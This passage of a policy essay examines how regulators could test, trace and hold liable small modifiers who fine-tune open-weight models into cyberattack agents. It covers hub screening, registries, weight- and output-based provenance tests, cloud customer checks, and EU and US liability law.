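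Payment also affects independence, because a modifier that chooses its tester can look for a lenient one. When the European Commission appoints experts, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI model provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The rule makes sense, but a strict reading could exclude many of the most experienced firms, because AI developers are their natural customers. A regulator could instead collect a fee from modifiers and assign the testers itself.

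### Model hubs

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and other unsafe code. These scans protect the person who downloads a model, but they don't test whether the model can attack someone else's computer.

Between 2023 and 2025, the company also ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which automatically tested thousands of submitted models, many of them fine-tuned by outsiders, on the same benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Developers submitted their models to get a good ranking, and they would have less reason to volunteer for a test that might create legal duties. Still, the leaderboard shows that a hub can test derivatives on a scale that no government institute has attempted, although question-and-answer tests cost much less than agent tests and need no sandboxed network.

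Unlike an outside tester, a hub could hold back a new file until a check was complete. It could first look at each model's description and base model, then run a short cyber test only on models that looked relevant. A modifier who objected could still upload the files to another hub or share them directly. Screening would therefore work best on people who are careless or want to follow the rules, and would do little to stop criminals.

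### How many derivatives could anyone test?

Osborne, Ding and Kirk counted 348,181 models on Hugging Face for *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024). A year later, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* covered 1.86 million, more than five times as many. Nobody has an exact count of modified models, because many uploaders don't name the model they started from. The totals also include image and speech models and copies that differ only in file format.

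Use is far more concentrated. In the 2024 count, over 70% of models had no downloads, and 1% of models accounted for 99% of all downloads.

Government capacity is tiny by comparison. Since September 2025, NIST has published items on DeepSeek's 2025 models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. That makes about six open-weight releases or families in a little over a year. The institutes also do unpublished work, so suppose they could do 10 full evaluations of derivatives a year, or 100 with much more funding.

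The next table assumes that half of the 1.86 million models are derivatives, that the 1% figure applies to them too, and that one in 50 of the popular derivatives comes from a highly capable base model. The first and last fractions are guesses, chosen to show how the calculation works.

| Group | Number of models | Share tested at 10 a year | Share tested at 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All derivatives | 930,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
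| The most downloaded 1% | 9,300 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Those built on highly capable bases | 186 | 5% | 54% |

Testing every derivative is not feasible. If the number of models keeps growing and the number of evaluations doesn't, the already small percentages in the first row will shrink. The last group is small enough to supervise. A 40-task screening test of all 186 models would cost about $74,000 at $10 a run. The institutes could then reserve their full evaluations for the models that came close to the legal threshold.

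Screening the whole group would be much better than taking a random sample from it. Suppose that four of the 186 models are over the threshold and an institute fully tests 20 chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one of the four is:

1 − (166/186 × 165/185 × 164/184 × 163/183) ≈ 37%

A random sample can still show roughly how common such models are and may encourage modifiers to test honestly, but it will usually miss the individual models that matter.

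A model's popularity is also an imperfect measure of its danger. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes a growing group of intermediaries that specialise in compressing and adapting other people's models. A list of the most downloaded derivatives would therefore include many compressed copies, which seldom have new abilities. A specialised attack agent might have only 50 downloads, and one of them could be enough to cause harm. Download counts also identify a model too late, since they are high only after its weights have spread.

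An institute could better choose which models to test by prioritizing derivatives whose descriptions mention security training or whose base model already scores well on cyber tests. It could apply both criteria on the day a model is uploaded. Both depend on people honestly describing the models they modify, so the institute should reserve some tests for models chosen at random.

### Joint testing of base and modified models

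The original developer and the modifier could also divide the testing. Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, who studies operations management at Oxford, propose this in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They argue that a modified model's behavior results from both the original training and the later changes, so neither party can test it adequately alone.

The original developer would run standard benchmarks on the base model in a general setting and publish the results with any known risks. The modifier would test the adapted model in its intended setting, using measures suited to it. Someone would also keep a copy of the base model so that, if the modified version later did something harmful, investigators could give both versions the same inputs and compare the results.

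| Base model shows the problem? | Modified model shows it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The modification, or the way people use the model |
| Yes | Yes | The original model, unless the modification made it worse |
| Yes | No | The modification removed or hid it |
| No | No | Neither, or the tests missed it |

The first row protects the original developer. Hacker and Holweg think the developer should generally not be liable for risks that arise only from a customer's use of the model, with exceptions such as when it fails to give adequate instructions or warn about known limits. This arrangement suits open-weight models well because the base model usually stays available for comparison, whereas a company that offers its model only through its own servers may retire the old version.

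The testers would plan their tests with failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to rank the ways a product might fail. A team usually scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. If the makers of a coding agent scored accidental file deletion at 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 and criminal use of the agent to find security flaws at 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, they would test for the second problem first, even though it is less likely.

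Such an exercise is important for agents because the modifier's half of the testing would otherwise be too narrow. Testing a coding agent only in its intended setting shows whether it writes good code. But people who download the weights can use them for anything, so the makers of an open derivative also have to consider other settings.

Comparing a base model with its derivative is also less conclusive for abilities than for errors. If a model falsely accuses someone of a crime only after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. But suppose a base model knows a lot about software flaws but uses tools badly, and a modifier teaches it to use tools. The derivative then passes a cyber test that the base model failed, although most of the relevant knowledge came from the original developer. Wallace and colleagues found a similar pattern in gpt-oss. A worst-case test by the original developer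 would reveal more of this ability than standard benchmarks do, so joint testing would work better if it included one.

### Testing before or after the weights spread

The main disagreement is over how much of the testing burden should fall on original developers. Those who would rely on them can argue that a company spending tens of millions of dollars on a model can afford to test it, and can still decide not to publish it. After publication, UK AISI writes, options such as monitoring users or withdrawing the model "are lost permanently". Copies of a dangerous derivative can't be recalled either if testing identifies it a month after its upload.

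Williams and colleagues, however, doubt that original developers can predict every modification. A test before release covers only the training data and scaffolds available at the time, but people may keep modifying the model for years. For example, an earlier developer could not have included CyberFactory's training exercises in its tests. The original developer may also be in a country that doesn't require such a test.

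This second argument is a better reason to repeat the worst-case test than to test every derivative. If better training methods appear, someone can apply them to the few strongest open models and learn roughly what anyone modifying those models could now achieve. The original developer could repeat the test once or twice a year while its model was still widely used, or an institute could do so with the public weights. Neither could recall the model if the result was bad, but the developer could hold back its next release.

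Late tests can also lead a hub to remove a dangerous derivative, which makes it harder to find even if copies survive, and lead security agencies to warn the owners of vulnerable software. UK AISI treats the four-to-seven-month gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Testing a new derivative quickly would show them whether fine-tuning had shortened that gap.

Requiring modifiers to test their own models before uploading them avoids both problems, because the test examines the actual derivative while the modifier can still keep the weights private. Testing is expensive, so a law could require it only of people who train a capable model on security tasks or go beyond the conditions that the original developer tested. A graduate student who stayed within those conditions could rely on the developer's results.

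## How small modifiers could be identified

Before anyone can test a modified model, they have to know that it exists. An order for thousands of chips can show that a developer is approaching a compute threshold, but a capability trigger gives no similar warning, because dangerous abilities develop during training, where outsiders can't see them. Outsiders don't know whose model to test until it is released, and some developers keep their models private.

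### From download to release

Suppose again that a two-person team trains a 32-billion-parameter open model on hacking exercises. The team could become visible at several points.

| Stage | What someone else could record | How the team could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the base model | The hub's log of the request, with an account name if the team signed in | Download without an account or copy the files from a friend |
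| Renting chips | The customer's account, payment details and chip-hours | Use its own machines or divide the work among providers |
| Using a fine-tuning service | The same, plus the base model and training data | Run the training itself |
| Publishing the weights | The uploader's account, the files and the declared base | Use a throwaway account, a smaller hub or a direct transfer |
| Selling access to the model | The seller's identity and the model's answers | Keep the model for private use |

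Downloading a popular model is weak evidence that someone will modify it, because most people who download one never do. Publishing a modified model gives much better evidence, since the files can be examined, but that evidence comes late. If a team owns its chips and never publishes, the download may be the only trace it leaves before someone uses the model in an attack.

### Registration

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases in which developers would have to enter qualifying models before releasing them to the public. Each entry would give the responsible organisation's name and contact details and describe the model's size, training data, compute, test results, security and openness. Developers would check their entries twice a year, but they wouldn't need a licence.

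Most of the proposed thresholds, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, are far too high to identify small modifiers. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP applies to dangerous fields such as cyberattack and autonomous replication, but only if the developer trained the model primarily on data from such a field or someone has shown that the model makes harm in that field easier.

The word "primarily" would exempt most agentic fine-tuning. In Zhuo and colleagues' version of Qwen3-32B, for example, simulated hacking made up less than 0.002% of all the training data. Such a model would not have to be registered until someone had demonstrated a dangerous ability, so an authority couldn't use the registry to decide which models to test.

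A registry for modifiers would need a simpler condition for registration, such as training a listed base model on security tasks. The entry could also be much shorter. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer group similar versions into a family and report only the name of any version that doesn't substantially exceed the others. A legislature could adapt this by requiring an outside modifier to give only a contact, the exact base version, the type of training and the place of publication.

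They would also require every registrant to have a legally recognised entity. Cursor meets that condition, but a student or an informal group of volunteers may not, so a registry meant for small modifiers would have to accept individuals.

The EU has no register of this kind. Article 71 of the AI Act sets up a database for high-risk AI systems, and Hacker and Holweg propose adding two voluntary collections. One would hold reference copies of original general-purpose models, and the other would record the main features of modified ones. Companies that want to appear responsible might join, as might academic groups that already publish their methods, but someone building an attack tool would not.

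McKernon and colleagues want business users to check that a model is registered before using it, which would give modifiers a commercial reason to comply. This check would have little effect on a free model that individuals download for themselves.

### What hubs know about a model's origin

A hub may have only a username and an email address for an account, although it may also hold payment details for paying customers. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from in a field called "base_model", but the field is optional and the company doesn't verify it.

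*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the base-model tag on only 29.6% of about 1.9 million models, and declared training datasets on only 7.1%. Some untagged models were trained from scratch and have no base to declare, so the share of derivatives missing the tag is lower than 70.4%.

Uploaders sometimes name the base model in the model card, the free-text description on a model's page. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports a simple test in which a program that extracted model names from the cards found the right base for 54.3% of 2,055 links between derivatives and their bases. But a third of the models on Hugging Face have no card, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

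Popular models aren't necessarily well documented. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found that information about limitations, responsible use and other matters specific to AI was often weak or missing.

It is harder to say how often a declared base is wrong. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that errors can arise innocently, for example when a third party re-uploads someone else's model, but not all do. In 2024, outsiders showed that the makers of Llama3-V had copied much of it from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

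A hub could require the field and include "trained from scratch" and "unknown" as options. This would reduce accidental omissions, and a false answer would at least be a definite claim that someone could check.

### Reading a model's origin from its weights

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually leaves much of their structure intact. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use this to compare models without running them. For each weight matrix W, they calculate its overall size:

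t(W) = √(sum of the squares of all the weights in W)

This gives one number for each layer of the network. If the numbers for two models rise and fall together across the layers, their correlation is close to 1, which suggests that the models share a base model.

Qwen3-4B and its "Thinking" version, which Alibaba trained further to reason, had a correlation of 0.999. Correlations between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, which have the same maker but different architectures and training data, averaged 0.479. The signal also survived quantisation and merging, which combines the weights of several models. If it survives a large company's reasoning training, a six-day run like DeepSWE's probably wouldn't erase it.

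Some weight tests are less robust. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two older methods gave clearly lower similarity scores for some heavily fine-tuned models. A very heavy modification like Cursor's would be harder to identify than most small ones.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) turns several published methods into a public tool. The tool compares samples from matching positions in two models, along with statistics for each layer. For a seven-billion-parameter model, it takes about two minutes and reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes. At that speed, 100 machines would need about 40 days to scan 2.9 million repositories, roughly the number on Hugging Face in July 2026. Many of those repositories, however, hold other kinds of model or formats the tool can't read.

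The tool identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives in the main test and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Because these samples are small, at 95% confidence the true success rate could be as low as about 80% and the false-match rate as high as nearly 3%.

Merged models have several parents, so finding one match isn't enough. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average. If x₁ and x₂ are samples from two parents and y is the matching sample from the merged model, then:

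y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, where α₁ + α₂ = 1

The tool finds the shares α₁ and α₂ that fit best. Monarch-7B is a merge of three models, and its maker had published their shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated them as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the tester has to supply a list of possible parent models, and if the list omits the real ones, the fitted shares can be misleading.

A determined modifier can disguise the weights by reordering or rotating parts of the network, so that the model gives the same answers but its weights no longer line up with the base model's. This defeats three of the tool's four types of evidence. The fourth uses singular values, which describe how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs and don't change under such rearrangements. Bin Adil and Aamir accept that someone willing to do much more retraining could probably evade the tool altogether.

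Distillation leaves nothing for any weight test to find, because the new model shares no weights with its teacher.

False accusations are another risk. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied having used Alibaba's model, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. An authority should treat a match as a reason to ask for training records, and should let the modifier respond before deciding.

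### When only the answers are available

If a company sells access to a modified model without publishing it, outsiders have to work from its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same short, random prompts to the suspect model and the possible base. They measure how often both produce the same next token:

μ = prompts with the same next token / all prompts

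The test also compares the suspect model with several control models that can't be its parents. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible base model on 55% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%. That gap is nearly seven standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The result still depends on choosing good controls, because two unrelated models trained for the same specialised job may also agree unusually often.

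In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) look at how a model's answers change when they swap neighbouring letters in a few words of a prompt. Each swap tends to affect a derivative's answers in much the same way as its base model's.

Other tests also need the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which some services provide. Fine-tuning makes a model's training examples more probable, and later derivatives inherit the increase. Ogawa and colleagues use this to work out which models are related and which came first.

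*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether one model derives from another, based on the order in which the base model saw its training data. Models tend to remember later examples better, and their fine-tuned versions keep traces of this pattern. The test requires the original developer's training records, so anyone else would need Alibaba's help to use it on a Qwen derivative.

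| Test | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters | Found 80–90% of derivatives; 90–95% of its matches were right |
| Han and colleagues | 149 variants and unrelated models | Found about 40% of derivatives with a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Ogawa and colleagues | 25 small family trees | Named the right parent 74% of the time when testers had the fine-tuning examples |
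| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Over 40 fine-tuned models | Very strong evidence in all but six cases |

Much of the gap between the top two rows probably comes from differences in the test sets. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that the benchmark Han and colleagues used includes merged and distilled models and altered system prompts. On the same benchmark, an older method with access to the models' internals found 63% of derivatives at the same false-alarm rate.

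When derivatives are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make a large share of matches wrong. If an authority checked 1,000 hosted models and 50 of them were derived from the base model it was looking for, a test with a 40% detection rate would find about 20 of them. It would also wrongly flag nine or ten of the other 950, so about a third of its matches would be mistakes.

Nikolić and colleagues designed their test for modifiers who don't try to evade it, and acknowledge that someone could hide the resemblance by adding noise to a model's answers. Ogawa and colleagues leave out merged models and assume that the tester has every model in the tree and knows which tasks their makers trained them on. An authority investigating an unfamiliar hacking agent would rarely have all of those models and that information.

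### Cloud and fine-tuning services

A cloud provider could identify a modifier before the modified model exists if "know your customer" rules, which governments already impose on banks, required it to check who was renting its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals for checks on a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. The provider would also add up chip-hours and issue a warning when a customer reached a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes requiring providers to refuse large amounts of compute to anyone they haven't verified.

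In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large AI training runs by foreigners. The proposal has since stalled. It partly carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks still have some legal basis because they also rested on an order Trump signed at the end of his first term. Even if the department completed the rule, it wouldn't cover American modifiers, and the reporting duty was aimed at much larger training runs than those of small modifiers.

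Existing records are more limited. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), large AI platforms tie requests to an authenticated account, but this is not a full identity check. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. An investigator who learned of a suspicious model six months later might find the most useful logs already deleted.

Small training runs are also hard to identify. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A warning set at 1% of that would come after nearly 700,000 chip-hours, but the DeepSWE run took only 9,216. Zhuo and colleagues' largest run needed at most about 83, or roughly ten hours on eight chips. A warning set low enough to catch that run would also catch university coursework, drug research and film rendering. A cloud provider can't tell from chip-hours alone whether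 a customer is training a hacking agent or a translation model.

A managed fine-tuning service can learn more because it runs the training software and may hold the data. Fireworks AI, for example, could have known before the public did that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi. A law could require these services to record the base model and flag jobs that train a highly capable one on security exercises. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses a related idea for users of hosted models, in which automated monitoring would keep and inspect logs only when it found strong signs of particular kinds of misuse.

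Customers can avoid these checks by buying their own chips, using a provider in another country or splitting the work between several companies. Zhuo and colleagues' run was so small that a modifier wouldn't need to split it to avoid the checks.

### One step back and one step forward

EU food law makes products traceable without a central record of every transaction. Since 2005, each food business has had to be able to identify its suppliers and the businesses it supplies. If inspectors find contaminated flour, they can follow the companies' records from one business to the next. Shops don't have to record who buys each loaf.

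Tracing an open derivative one step back would mean recording the exact version of the base model and where it came from. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would identify the version even if someone renamed the file. Tracing one step forward is harder because a modifier who publishes on a hub doesn't know who downloads the model. The modifier could record where it published the files, and the hub could link the model to any later derivative that named it as a source.

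Like the food rule, a record-keeping rule could exempt ordinary users and cover only people who publish a modified model or use one in a business. An authority that found a dangerous modified model could then trace it to its base model and look for others made from the same base.

A model's record back to the original is incomplete if any modifier along the way failed to record their source correctly. If each modifier had a 70% chance of doing so correctly, only about 34% of third-generation models would have a complete record. Tests of the models' weights could fill some of the gaps. Food businesses are easier for inspectors to trace because they have premises and usually registered owners, while a model's maker may be using an anonymous account in another country.

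### Privacy and open-source objections

Customer checks collect personal and business information about many people who pose no danger. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* notes that critics think such checks for cloud services conflict with other rules, including privacy rules. A public register of people who train hacking agents would also expose legitimate security researchers to criminals. McKernon and colleagues favour keeping sensitive entries confidential, though a confidential register can still leak.

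Open-source developers have further reasons to object. Many contribute under pseudonyms, and some live in countries where publishing security work under their own name could get them into trouble. Paperwork that is minor for a company might stop a volunteer from sharing a model.

The best reply is to limit identification to derivatives of the most capable base models. An authority could publish a list of these bases, and hubs could compare every new upload with it. The comparison would use the model's files and wouldn't require the uploader's name. The hub would ask for a verified contact only if the files matched a listed base and the model wasn't just a compressed copy, so someone who fine-tuned a small model to write poetry could remain anonymous. The hub could keep the contact private unless a legal order required disclosure.

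This would reduce the number of people affected from hundreds of thousands to perhaps a few hundred, if the earlier rough estimate is anywhere near right. It would miss a dangerous agent built from an unlisted base, and the authority would have to update the list as cheaper models improved. Uploaders could also move to hubs that didn't take part. An authority could still scan public files on those hubs, but a match would identify only the base model, not the person who used it.

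## How small modifiers could be held responsible

Finding the person who modified a model is only useful if the law gives an authority or a victim a claim against them. For example, three people might each spend a few hundred dollars training Qwen3-32B on the same hacking exercises. A hobbyist uploads the result to a hub for free under an open-source licence. A start-up with €2 million in annual turnover sells it as an agent that searches customers' software for flaws. An attacker uses it to break into companies. All three used the same compute and made the same model, so they would fall on the same side of any compute or capability trigger. Existing law treats them very differently, because it depends mainly on how they supplied the model and what they intended.

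| | Hobbyist | Start-up | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act rules for models | No duties | No duties below the one-third threshold | No duties if the model stays private |
| EU product liability | Exempt | Liable without fault for some harm to individuals | Little relevance |
| Negligence | Possible, but hard to prove | More likely, especially towards customers | Victims can sue for deliberate harm instead |
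| Computer-crime law | Depends on intent or belief | None if customers authorise the tests | The main remedy |

### Fines and exemptions under the AI Act

Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the AI Act's duties for model providers apply only to commercial supply. A company that gives a model away can therefore be a provider, but a true hobbyist can't. It is less clear whether someone who posts free models to attract consulting work counts as a provider.

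If the hobbyist did count as a provider, the open-source exemption would remove most of the paperwork, provided the hobbyist also published information about the model's architecture and use, as the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires. The hobbyist would still have to cooperate with the Commission and meet the duties on copyright and training data. The start-up couldn't use the exemption, because it charges for its agent.

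A provider risks a fine if it breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives the Commission misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the start-up, 3% of turnover is only €60,000, so the maximum is €15 million, or seven and a half years' revenue. If it had instead broken the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, the maximum would have been €60,000, because the Act applies the lower figure to small firms for AI systems but not for models. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so the start-up would probably pay far less than €15 million, but a small firm can't tell from the Act how much less.

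The start-up's training used far too little compute to make it the provider of a new model. It could still become the provider of a high-risk AI system, since a company can do so without training a model. CERRE gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general chat system and takes on the high-risk duties because it changed the system's purpose. But searching software for flaws is not on the Act's list of high-risk purposes, and according to a recital, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. CERRE also points out that a rule based on a system's purpose fits agents badly, since an agent may do high-risk work that nobody deliberately assigned to it.

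### The new Product Liability Directive

The start-up faces a greater risk of liability under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, but the directive doesn't settle whether a file of weights does on its own.

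Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially takes on the manufacturer's liability. Where product safety rules set no threshold for substantial modification, the directive uses a test close to the one for machines described earlier, but the change must also affect the product's performance, purpose or type.

This test does not depend on compute, so even a very small run that trained a general model to hack could easily meet it. The start-up would probably count as a manufacturer in any case, because it sells the agent under its own name.

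The condition about control matters more to the original developer. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an open-source licence expressly permits modification. If a court treated the licence as consent, Alibaba could be liable for defects the start-up introduced. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to an added component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. That favours Alibaba, but expressly permitting modification goes further than failing to prohibit it.

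The hobbyist is exempt because the directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Posting the model on an open repository doesn't change this, but the hobbyist would lose the exemption by charging for it or by collecting users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. If the start-up builds the hobbyist's free model into its agent, the start-up, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects.

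The directive covers little of the damage that a cyberattack usually does. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data that they don't use for work. If the start-up's agent wiped a customer's network during a test, an employee who kept family photographs on it could claim the cost of recovering them. The customer could not claim under the directive for a week of lost production, and would have to rely on its contract or on negligence.

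An agent is also probably not defective just because a criminal can use it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a court must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. One recital describes this as use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which seems to exclude criminal hacking. The start-up is in a worse position if a criminal exploits a security hole in the agent itself, because someone else's crime doesn't reduce the start-up's liability for damage that a defect helped cause.

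Claimants get help with proof. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the start-up to hand over relevant evidence, such as test logs, and must presume a defect if the start-up refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

The start-up could defend itself by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. That defence suits a garage that has replaced a car's brakes, but fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network. The start-up would therefore need other evidence, such as the side-by-side tests of the base and modified models that Hacker and Holweg propose.

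### Negligence and the value of a test result

The hobbyist's main exposure is to negligence, which in most countries doesn't require any commercial activity. The victim has to show that the hobbyist owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the damage. American courts sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution when:

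B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If an untested hacking model has a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $50,000, so a $4,000 test looks worthwhile. In court, the victim would have to convince a judge or jury that the 5% estimate is right, and there is almost no record of such harm to base it on.

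If the hobbyist's own logs show that the model can break into a realistic network, the hobbyist can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack. If a serious test finds no such ability, the result is good evidence that the hobbyist took care. Not testing is not a complete defence, because courts ask what a reasonable person would have known. But as long as hardly any modifiers test for cyber skill, the victim will struggle to prove that a reasonable one would have done so.

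A stranger's crime makes causation harder to prove. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema in Scotland and the blaze damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owners were not liable. Nobody had told them about earlier attempts to start fires there, and the court might have decided differently if they had known. A bad test result would give a modifier a similar warning. American courts are often more willing to hold someone liable when the risk of that crime is what made their conduct careless.

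The victim must also show that the attack would not have happened without this derivative. An attacker who could have downloaded five other equally good models would probably have used one of them instead. Many courts also refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence unless the parties had a special relationship. The start-up's customers have a contract to sue on, while strangers attacked with the hobbyist's model usually don't.

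### Computer crime

The attacker faces prison for the break-ins, whatever tool they used. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access and intentional damage to computers. It targets attacks more than toolmaking, although prosecutors can also charge people who help or conspire. Some victims can sue under the Act, but not for the negligent design of software, so it would be little use against a careless hobbyist.

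British and EU law apply earlier, when the tool is made. It is an offence under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act to make, adapt or supply a program or data intending that someone use it for hacking. An EU directive of 2013 requires member states to punish people who make or distribute programs designed or adapted primarily for such attacks, if they intend that use. Fine-tuning a model on computer break-ins in order to commit them fits the word "adapt" well.

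The British offence also covers someone who supplies a tool *believing* it is likely to be used for hacking. A high test score wouldn't prove this belief, since many dangerous tools have mostly honest users. The case would be stronger if the hobbyist had read messages from people asking for help with ransomware and kept the download page open. The start-up commits no crime by attacking systems with their owners' consent.

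A legislature could also define a crime by what someone has trained a model to do. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. This works because no one has a good reason to make such a model. But defenders and attackers train on the same hacking exercises, so a similar law for cyberattack would still need to require criminal intent.

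### Why a modifier may prefer not to know

Liability can discourage testing, even though it is meant to make people careful. Suppose again that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and that a dangerous model would cause $1 million of damage. A reliable test costs $4,000. If the test shows that the model is dangerous, the modifier keeps it private and loses $20,000 of business. Testing therefore costs the modifier $5,000 on average ($4,000 + 5% × $20,000), but prevents $50,000 of expected harm (5% × $1 million).

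| Modifier's liability | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for dangers it knew about | $0 | $5,000 | No |
| For all harm, and it can pay in full | $50,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| For all harm, but it owns only $30,000 | $1,500 | $5,000 | No |
| The same, but the test costs $400 | $1,500 | $1,400 | Just |

In the first row, the test can only hurt the modifier. The Product Liability Directive avoids this, at least for the harm it covers. A manufacturer can argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The court judges that claim by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time rather than by what the manufacturer knew, so a start-up cannot rely on this defence just because it never tested its agent.

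Strict liability doesn't help when the modifier has too little to lose, as in the third row. With these numbers, anyone with less than $100,000 would be better off not testing. A start-up can put itself in the same position by placing a risky product in a separate company with few assets, and a student may be in it already. A larger damages award wouldn't make testing worthwhile, because the modifier can't pay more than it owns.

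A cheaper test changes the result more than a heavier penalty does. The $400 in the last row is the rough cost of the 40-task screening test described earlier, assuming the test is reliable enough for this purpose. Governments could lower the cost further by running the test for small modifiers for free.

### Making the test pay

A duty to run a basic test would remove the option of staying ignorant, but someone has to enforce it. Suppose an authority caught 10% of the modifiers who skipped the $4,000 test and took everything they had. The modifier with $30,000 would then expect to lose about $4,350 by not testing, still less than the $5,000 cost of complying. A hub that refused to publish certain models without a test report would work better, because a modifier who skipped the test would be certain to lose the upload immediately, though some would upload elsewhere.

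The duty would also strengthen claims for damages in Europe. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. If the basic test were such a requirement, a start-up that skipped it would have to prove that its agent was not defective, and the victim wouldn't need to reconstruct how the agent worked.

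Modifiers who test their models and report bad results need some protection, or they will have reason to choose easy tests. In American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although crimes and accidents aren't covered. A similar rule for modifiers could stop an authority or claimant from using a promptly reported result as proof of fault. This protection would have to end if the modifier published the weights anyway. Otherwise, modifiers could release a model they knew to be dangerous and still be protected because they had reported it.

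Insurance could cover damages that a small modifier cannot afford, and could also lead to more testing. In the example, an insurer covering the full loss would have to charge at least $50,000 for the untested model. If the model passed a test that misses only 2% of dangerous models, the chance that it was dangerous would fall to about one in 1,000, and the premium could fall to around $1,000 plus the insurer's costs. An insurer would therefore probably insist on a test before offering cover.

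Insurers would struggle to find the real figures, though. They have few past claims to work from, and one published model could contribute to hundreds of attacks at once, the kind of loss they least want to cover. Compulsory insurance would also amount to a ban for most hobbyists. It makes more sense for firms like the start-up, whose customers may already demand cover.

Victims may also be able to collect from a richer business. When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the directive lets the victim claim the full amount from any of them, and the businesses divide it among themselves later. If a defect in a commercially supplied base model contributed to the harm, Alibaba might have to pay the start-up's share as well as its own. Alibaba could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the model, unless the modification was within its control.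 A great deal of money could therefore depend on the meaning of an open-source licence, which is unsettled.

Hubs are less exposed to liability. An online marketplace can become liable if it leads an average consumer to believe that it, or a trader under its control, supplies the product, and then fails to identify a responsible business within a month of the victim's request. A hub that offers free downloads under the uploaders' names probably doesn't meet the first condition. A hub that did meet it would have a strong reason to verify the identities of commercial uploaders.

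Where nobody can pay, the directive lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money. A levy on companies that publish highly capable base models could fund a scheme for victims of cyberattacks, but it wouldn't make any individual modifier more careful.

### How a weak rule can backfire

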